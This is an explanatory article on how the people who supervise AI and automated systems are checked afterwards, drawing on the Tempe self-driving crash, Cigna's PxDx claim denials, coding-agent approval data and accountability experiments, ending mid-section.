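# Retrospective review and spot checks of the people who supervise AI systems

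## What operators do and why they are checked afterwards

An operator is a person who supervises an automated or AI-assisted system and must check its output or step in when it fails. In a retrospective review, a reviewer later examines recorded evidence of how the operator did this, such as a cabin video, a log of decisions or a history of approvals. Reviewing the whole record could take as much effort as doing the work twice, so reviewers often make spot checks instead. A spot check covers a small selected part of an operator's work, either live or from the record.

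Organisations employ operators because automated systems fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and in some fields because the law requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks require it. It judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so assigning someone to the role is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and otherwise treats it as a formality.

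### Three jobs

A safety operator sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Operators don't need to intervene for most of a shift, but when they do, they may have only a second or two to react. In one such case, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian after its operator had been looking at a phone.

Clerks and clinicians who sign off AI-assisted decisions usually have more time. A clerk might receive a benefit claim that software has already assessed, and have to notice that the income records contradict what the claimant declared. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital case in which an AI tool marks suspicious regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist looks at the image and decides what to do. In their scheme, a senior radiologist audits those decisions using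 software that stores the diagnoses for this purpose. The senior radiologist is a reviewer in the sense used here.

The third job belongs to the engineer who approves the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and carries out the steps needed to build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The engineer approves the finished code, which usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it enters the shared code base. The engineer also approves actions the agent takes while working, such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. These actions can do damage that never shows up in the code.

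The safety operator works continuously, and a camera can film the work. A clerk or an engineer instead gives separate approvals, and an approval looks the same in a log whether or not anyone read the case.

### Complacency, bias and the rubber stamp

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers often add conditions. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses a definition from earlier work in which a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The norm matters because without one, a missed failure might only be bad luck. Requiring worse performance is less useful to a reviewer, who wants to find the habit before it causes an accident.

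Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI-suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Relying on a machine's silence can be more dangerous than relying on its advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect among clinicians is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

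Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining it. It can result from complacency or from a queue that allows ten seconds per case. Automation bias can also cause it, even where the operator has full authority to disagree. The EDPS sees this bias in the use of a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score, an arrangement that some authors call "quasi-automation". In other jobs, operators have this authority only on paper, and the EDPS notes that they may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. If a reviewer finds that a clerk in such a job has approved everything, the fault may lie in how the employer set up the job.

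Operators supervise a more reliable machine less carefully because their checks rarely find anything wrong. Suppose an engineer approves 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request appears about once in twenty working days, and the other 1,999 inspections find nothing. Each of those is fair evidence that the next will also find nothing, and every inspection takes time the engineer could use for other work. Inspecting less often is close to reasonable, at least for an operator who will not suffer the consequences of the one dangerous request. The effect is stronger when failures are extremely rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of any failure.

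In the classic experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people working with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

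That experiment compared automation whose reliability was steady with automation whose reliability changed, rather than good automation with bad. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* partly fills this gap by citing a study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. A review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), supports the condition about competing tasks, as it also places complacency where manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. This fits the engineer and the clinician, who nearly always have other work to do. It fits the safety operator less well, since watching is supposed to be the whole job, unless the operator is also using a phone. Half an hour at a simulator is also weak evidence about the sixth hour of a shift.

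### Three ways to fail

Operators fail because they deliberately break rules, try to save effort or involuntarily lose attention. The distinction matters because a later check can influence how they act beforehand only through what they expect to happen.

Deliberate rule-breaking is the clearest case, as when a safety operator picks up a phone at the wheel knowing that the company bans it. This is easier to deter because the rule is easy to obey, the breach is easy to see on video, and the operator decides at a definite moment whether to commit it.

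Saving effort is also a choice, but a less clear-cut one, and an operator may make it dozens of times a day under pressure to get on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview-based study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it can authorise any code hidden in the script. The prospect of a check can make engineers read prompts more thoroughly,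 but this doesn't help when the prompt leaves out what they need to know, and a reviewer who penalises them for approving such a prompt will mostly teach them to resent the review.

Involuntary loss of attention is different, because the operator never decides on it. Drivers, for example, can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that several studies find people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes a progressive decline in vigilance among people who must watch a system that hardly ever fails. Its full title also states that mind wandering is independent of how reliable the automation is. If so, mind wandering is not just an extreme form of trust in the machine, and telling operators to trust the machine less will not fix it.

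The threat of a check should therefore deter phone use and unread approvals more than it prevents mind-wandering. It may still help attention a little by giving operators a reason to come to work rested or ask for a break, but shorter stints and a redesigned task probably help more. Deliberate and involuntary lapses also overlap. Boredom can lead an attentive person to pick up the phone, and an operator who at first chooses to approve without reading may come to do it automatically.

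### How closely people look now

The best recent figures come from coding agents, because the software records users' decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for users' loss of attention. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a diligent engineer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

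Anthropic's post describes a test of attention that used a case with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but each tester was shown only one such command, so these two rates compare different people. All the testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. That knowledge evidently did not make most of them read the prompts, though the study had no unevaluated group for comparison.

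The exact figure may be unreliable. Anthropic published it in support of a product change that hands most of these approvals to an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and an engineer who could lose a week's work might have looked harder. Even so, the measured catch rate is so low that the true rate could be much higher and still be poor.

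Evidence on finished code is more ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in public software projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because reviewers would have found fewer faults to comment on.

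Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample does not represent developers at large, and the results are self-reported, so people may well have understated such habits. Only 41 of the 203 reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so a later reviewer might have little to examine for the others.

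### Checking the person after the event

Retrospective review is easily confused with live alerts. A car can monitor its driver and, on detecting inattention, immediately warn the driver or switch off the driving assistance. Such an alert can prevent a crash, which later review cannot, and it works for unintended lapses as well as deliberate breaches. But it responds only to what its sensor measures. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat systems that sense force on the steering wheel by placing an object on the wheel. A reviewer watching the video would see the object. The reviewer can also consider circumstances that no alert was built to recognise, and notice patterns such as the same lapse occurring every Friday night. The review can then lead to a conversation, retraining, a changed shift pattern or a penalty.

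The other similar practice is auditing the AI system itself to check whether its outputs are accurate, fair and stable over time. The system can pass every such audit while its operator does the job badly. If the software makes no mistakes for a month, a clerk who approves everything unread has a perfect record of correct decisions, and only a review of the clerk's own conduct would reveal that nobody was checking. Bodkin and colleagues make a related distinction with "comprehension audits" for AI companies, which are so far only a proposal. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research work and question the people responsible for it, without AI assistance, and the work would stop if those people could not explain it. These audits would test what people understand, whereas retrospective review examines what they did.

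The effect of checks on an operator's conduct depends on their frequency, predictability and visibility. Frequency, or the check rate, is the probability that a reviewer will examine a given shift, decision or recording. Predictability is how well the operator can tell when a check will come; a check is unannounced if the operator does not know its timing. Visibility is how far operators know that checks take place and see anything come of them. An employer can set each of these separately, but neglecting one can easily make another less effective. For example, a company that reviews one shift in ten without ever telling its drivers may catch many lapses, but it gives the drivers no reason to avoid them.

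## What recordings and logs can show about an operator

A spot check can find only what the equipment recorded. For someone at a wheel or a control desk, that usually means video of the cabin, data on where the person looked, and a log of what the controls displayed and when anybody touched them. There is less data on clerks, clinicians and engineers, usually just how long each decision took, how often they disagreed with the machine, and sometimes a written reason. It is easy to read too much into any of these records. A clerk may decide quickly out of carelessness or because the case is easy, and a driver whose eyes are on the road may be thinking about something else.

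### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had several kinds of record to compare after the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with experimental driving software. On the evening of 18 March, one operator was supervising the car on a test route she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode. At 9:58 p.m. a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

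The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, partly so that the operator could take over, and not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

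A camera inside the car filmed the operator. About 15 minutes before the drive, she took a phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. The car then spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

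The operator gave investigators a different account. She said that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she had been using the dashboard tablet, where operators noted faults in the driving system. The video contradicted her about the phone. The tablet's log, which recorded everything on the screen and every action she took, showed that no alert had appeared near the time of the crash and that she had not touched the screen for about 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

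The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The cabin video alone would not have shown a reviewer these failings, or that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid conflicts with the driving system. In simulations that Volvo ran afterwards, assuming its sensors worked ideally, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

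### Video, gaze and interface logs

Cabin video is good evidence of visible behavior, such as holding a phone or falling asleep. It could also have shown whether Uber's operators kept their hands hovering over the steering wheel, as the company required. But video that shows no violation is much weaker evidence that an operator followed the rules, because cameras have blind spots. In Tempe, the phone went out of view as soon as the operator put it in the console. Investigators found a slot there that could have held a phone at a good angle for the driver, but the footage does not show whether she used it. The clearest footage of the phone was recorded before the car left the garage. A supervisor who sampled two minutes from the middle of the trip would have seen the operator glancing down, a little below a tablet she was supposed to use.

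Video can also mislead about what the operator could have seen. In the footage from the forward-facing cameras, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before the collision, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the footage. A police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. Anyone judging the operator from the video alone would probably have been too lenient.

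Gaze data show where an operator's eyes were pointing. An operator looking at the console cannot watch the road properly, so a long look away from the road is strong evidence of a lapse. A look at the road is much weaker evidence of attention, so gaze data are more useful for detecting phone use than mind-wandering.

Operators had to look at the tablet to do their job, so even a look away needs some context. The 34% figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how much a careful operator looked down on the same route. The 26.5-second glance is easier to judge because the tablet only accepted notes that took one or two touches while the car was moving, and no legitimate task should have needed that long. Summaries of gaze data also depend on the minimum glance length they count. Only seven of the operator's 23 glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more, so a tool that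 flagged glances of at least that length would have ignored the other 16.

An interface log shows what the screen displayed and which controls someone used. It can refute a claim to have been pressing buttons, as it did in Tempe, but only if the system reliably records every press. It cannot show that a person was not looking at the screen. The tablet also displayed the route and the car's movement, so the operator could have been reading it without touching it, but she was looking towards the bottom of the console, which makes this unlikely. The streaming records have a similar limit, since a show can play without anyone watching it. Neither record would have been conclusive alone, but together with the video they make her account hard to believe.

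About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system warned the operator that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet as her training required and soon switched the system back on. A reviewer who saw only the interface log could easily have concluded that she was prompt and competent. But her response shows only that she could react to an alert, and her job was mainly to notice problems that the system did not alert her to.

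Matching records in this way requires synchronized clocks, especially when the dispute is about a few seconds. NTSB investigators compared the driving software's data with data from the Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. An employer that buys cameras from one supplier and logging from another would need to check that the two systems' clocks agree before relying on a comparison.

### Eighteen operators caught using phones

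Uber could have examined footage like this long before the crash. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists 254 operators and 16 supervisors at the Tempe site, or about 16 operators per supervisor. At that ratio, a supervisor would have needed about eight hours a month to watch half an hour of footage of each operator.

Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked cabin videos at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone might have broken a rule. It could not document how often managers made the checks, because it kept records only of those that found an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used cabin video to identify 18 operators who had violated its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary scheme prescribed dismissal for any physical use of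 a phone while operating a test vehicle.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the crash operator's footage before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. An operator could do well on all three while paying little attention to the road. Supervisors also held a 10-to-15-minute debrief after each shift, but a debrief depends on what the operator chooses to mention.

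The 18 cases give almost no information about how common phone use was. To estimate a rate, Uber would have needed the total number of checks, including those that found nothing. Its records are consistent with 18 violations in 20 checks, which would suggest that most operators ignored the rule, but also with 18 in 2,000, which would suggest that most obeyed it.

Even a full count of the checks would not have shown how common phone use was, because most checks followed a report. Operators whom somebody suspects are probably more likely to be using their phones than the rest, so their violation rate would overstate the rate for everyone. The total of 18 is an undercount, since it leaves out every operator whose phone use nobody noticed. Dividing 18 by 254 gives about 7%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of operators who used their phones. The calculation assumes that nobody Uber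 left unchecked used a phone. It also compares cases from eleven months with the staff of one site at one moment, and the NTSB does not say that all 18 worked in Tempe.

Reports may also have become rarer because Uber removed the most likely witness from the car. Until the autumn of 2017 the company put two operators in each car, and a colleague in the passenger seat could easily see a phone. It then moved to a single operator, so reported violations could have fallen even if phone use had risen.

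The 18 cases show that operators repeatedly broke the ban and that managers knew it, which was reason enough to look at more footage. To get a useful estimate of how often operators broke the ban, Uber would have had to check shifts regardless of suspicion and record every result. Uber would have learned more from even a modest random sample than from these 18 cases.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. Uber described the system as a coaching tool. An outside review that Uber had commissioned recommended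 periodic, unannounced checks on operators, and an internal audit recommended performance measures that covered attentiveness.

The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. It was judging the design of the changes, and its account contains no measurements of operators' attentiveness before and after them. Uber also made the phone ban a separate policy that each operator had to acknowledge, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, so if attention did improve, it would be hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

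The gaze alerts direct a supervisor only to video that the sensor has flagged, so the supervisor may never see footage of an operator staring blankly at the road for an hour. Unannounced checks of unflagged footage would catch some of these cases, although a blank stare is hard to recognise on video too. The checks would also show how often the sensor misses phone use.

### Decision times and Cigna's denials

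For desk work, the time someone spends on a case is often the most revealing record. In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a doctor signed off on the denial.

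According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

The time spent on each claim in a batch can vary widely, so the average does not measure how long anyone thought about a particular claim. But one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, too many for her to have spent even a minute reading each patient's file. That would have taken more than 2,000 hours, and those two months contain only 1,416, including nights and weekends.

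Cigna already had these figures in a productivity report, a monthly scorecard that showed its medical directors how many PxDx cases each had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials, and that requiring manual review would be an "administrative hassle". The doctors who rubber-stamped denials were therefore not obviously deceiving their employer. A reviewer who blamed them individually for their speed would have missed that the company had designed the process to be fast.

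Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Former doctors said the figures on the scorecards were denials.

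PxDx, which matched codes against a list, was much simpler than a modern AI system. But the doctors, like many people who supervise AI, had to approve a machine's output and take responsibility for it. The lesson about timing should carry over well, since reading a file takes time whatever software assessed it first.

Less extreme times are harder to interpret. An experienced clerk may need only 20 seconds for a simple case, and a clerk who takes ten minutes may have gone to make coffee. The timer may also miss work done in another window. An employer's targets can also affect how long cases take. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Medical directors reportedly complained that they could not do those cases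 well in that time. If a doctor consistently took four minutes, that time would reflect the target as much as the doctor's habits.

Decision times are most useful for identifying decisions made too quickly. If nobody could read the required documents in the recorded time, the operator did not read them in that time. A longer time shows only that the operator could have read them. A log of which files the operator opened would be better evidence, because a decision made without opening the file is suspicious however long it took. But opening a file does not prove that anyone read it, and operators who know that a reviewer looks at these logs can learn to open the file and wait.

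### What the lawsuit adds

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the March 2025 ruling shows why statistics about a process may not settle what happened in one case (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, turned out not to have gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter to the patient and that the company had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system but offered no evidence of this, so the court accepted Cigna's account.

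The missing letters counted as evidence because Cigna said the system always produced them, much as the missing touches in Tempe counted because the tablet logged every touch. A missing record proves little when a system produces its records less reliably. The ruling also shows the value of recording how each decision was made. The scorecards could show that doctors had rejected claims in bulk, but a patient who wants to challenge a denial needs to know how their own claim was handled.

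The court dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because, according to Mondaq, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but it let them try again. It also let the other plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties by using PxDx when the plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity. Courthouse News pointed out that at this stage a court decides only whether a claim is plausible.

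Cigna continues to contest the case. Its motion to dismiss called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the parties were asking for more time, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named only two plaintiffs. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

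### How often operators disagree with the machine

An override rate is the share of cases in which an operator rejects or changes the machine's output. It is easy to calculate, and a rate of zero over thousands of varied cases looks bad. But the right rate depends on how often the machine is wrong, which the employer usually doesn't know.

The engineer from earlier approves 100 requests a day, of which one in 2,000 is dangerous. In a month of 20 working days, there is about a 37% chance that no dangerous request arrives. More than a third of careful engineers would therefore have nothing dangerous to refuse that month, and their logs could look identical to those of engineers who never read a request. How often people reject requests also depends on what they have to approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts.

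An override rate that looks healthy can also mislead. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of claims and two clerks each override it in 2%. One might be catching every error, while the other picks claims at random to look diligent and catches about one error in 50. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to find out which outputs were wrong, either by deciding some cases again or by planting cases with known answers.

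Sometimes an employer gets that knowledge by accident. If it discovers that its software misread one type of document for a week, it can look at what each operator did with those documents. An operator who approved them all at the usual speed was probably not checking them. This is stronger evidence than a yearly average if the fault was visible on the operator's screen.

Appeals are a poor substitute for such a test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and ProPublica reported that these denials typically involved bills of a few hundred dollars, which many patients would rather pay than dispute. With so few appeals, a doctor could wrongly deny many claims and still see few reversed.

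### Written reasons

Employers often ask operators to explain their decisions, on the theory that it is hard to justify a decision without thinking about it. An explanation proves more when it is specific. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a letter from Cigna saying that a $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary". The Cigna medical director who signed it had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Neither the stated reason nor her signature was evidence that she had looked at his case.

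When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency. This reason at least referred to his file, and it was specific enough for someone to see its flaw, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid.

A reviewer can check whether the operator's explanation includes a relevant fact that was not in the machine's output. Such a fact suggests that somebody consulted the case, but it does not show that the reasoning came before the decision, because operators can write a plausible justification after making up their minds. This check is becoming less reliable because a language model can now take details from the file and write a fluent explanation in a few seconds. A log showing that the operator opened the relevant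 documents before deciding would make the explanation more credible.

Asking operators for reasons can also change their decisions. If an operator must write a paragraph to overrule the machine but can agree with one click, the extra work can discourage overruling, especially when there is a queue. An employer could reduce this pressure by asking for an explanation of the same length for a random sample of approvals. This would also give reviewers something to examine in approvals, where rubber-stamping is most likely.

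## Whether expecting a review makes operators check the machine

Knowing that they may be asked for their reasons can affect how operators work, even before anyone reads their answers. Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to explain one's conduct to someone else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis on people who work with automation, distinguishes accountability from responsibility, an obligation that exists whether or not anyone follows it up. A clerk who signs off benefit claims is responsible for them, but is accountable in this sense only if a reviewer may come back with questions.

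The most direct evidence comes from experiments with people using an automated aid, some of whom expected to answer for their performance. Students who expected this generally made fewer errors. Professional pilots did not clearly improve when researchers told them they were accountable. The pilot result matters more for employers, because their operators are also experienced at their jobs.

### What an automated aid does to checking

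*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the simulated flight task used in much of this research. The screen has four parts. In one, the participant uses a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, which takes most of their attention. In two others, they press one button when the aircraft passes a marked point on a map and another when a gauge enters its red zone. In the fourth, an automated aid announces these events and tells the participant which button to press.

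The experimenters warn participants that the aid makes mistakes and that the map and gauges never do. In a session of 100 events, lasting a little over an hour, the aid fails to announce six events and gives a wrong instruction on six others. Participants make an error of omission when they miss an event because the aid did not announce it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradict. An office clerk would make the first kind of error by overlooking a contradiction that the software had not flagged, and the second by accepting a wrong recommendation without opening the file.

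Skitka first measured how much harm the aid did when nobody was accountable. Half of the 80 students worked with the aid and half without it. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the students without it, because the aid was usually right.

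These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They also reported trying as hard as the students without it. However, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of the wrong instructions. They answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed. The result is still a reason to try accountability, which might return some of that responsibility to the person.

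### Telling people to verify

An employer might hope to get the same result more cheaply by ordering people to check. Skitka tested such orders on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and explained to others both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

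The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The explanation did not reduce omissions.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or novices. The students' results are compatible with that conclusion, since those who had heard the explanation still followed more than two wrong instructions in six. Simply ordering students to check failed, even with a reminder on the screen, when nobody was going to ask them whether they had complied. That failure is relevant to organisations whose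 main safeguard is a policy that staff must check the AI system's output.

The second crew member is a poor model of a reviewer, because this person shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and had no particular reason to ask the pilot for an explanation. The result still suggests that employers should not expect much from simply assigning two busy people to the same screen.

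### Making students answer for their work

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students again did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid, and the experimenters made groups of them accountable for different aspects of their work. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who were accountable for nothing. According to Wilkins's summary, they made fewer errors of both omission and commission, whereas explaining the errors had not reduced omissions.

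Both helpful forms of accountability covered the errors that the experimenters were counting. People who expect questions about accuracy have a reason to look at the gauges, but looking takes time, so people who expect questions only about speed have a reason not to. Vague accountability may therefore achieve little. Nobody had told the testers in Anthropic's experiment what the evaluation was about, which may be one reason most of them approved a dangerous command. Their task was very different from the flight simulation, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an employer who wants operators to read what they approve should probably tell them that reviewers will check whether they did.

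A second experiment supports the same conclusion with a much worse machine. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

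Even if Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable students. The result also applies poorly to most operators of AI systems. People using an aid that is wrong in two cases out of five regularly see reasons to check it, but the engineer who sees one dangerous request in 2,000 has almost none, so the motivation to check would have to come from the review.

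### Professional pilots

The evidence from pilots is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Afterwards the researchers looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

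*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier conference abstract by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), covers the study of pilots and an experiment with students. On accountability, it reports only that people in both groups who perceived themselves as accountable were significantly more likely to verify the automation and made significantly fewer errors. The student experiment may well be the one published in 2000, so it should not count as separate support.

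The link between feeling accountable and checking is much weaker evidence that reviews work than an effect of imposed accountability would be. The researchers did not assign pilots at random to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may check their instruments and feel answerable for doing so, whatever anyone tells them. Pilots who happened to check carefully that day may also have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable. In either case, telling the other pilots to expect a review would not necessarily make them check more.

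The null result may have arisen because even the pilots in the comparison group felt accountable. Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and these pilots were flying in front of researchers, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. A real effect might also have been too small for the experiment to detect. But the pilots did have room to improve. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in pilot simulations nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire.

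The distinction between felt and imposed accountability matters for AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues expect that their proposed comprehension audits would encourage staff to understand their work better, and they cite the 1996 abstract as experimental evidence. The abstract does describe experiments, but the finding they rely on compares people who felt accountable with people who did not, and the experimental comparison found no difference for the pilots. The audits could still have this effect, because staff would know that the auditors can stop a project, a far more serious consequence than anything a pilot faced in a simulator. Bodkin and colleagues treat this encouragement as a secondary benefit, and the main purpose of the audits does not depend on it.

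The results from the pilots suggest that it may not be enough for an employer to announce reviews. Operators have to believe that the questions will come, and care about the answers. Experiments that vary the check rate are needed to show how far that belief depends on the number of reviews.

### Why having to explain can help

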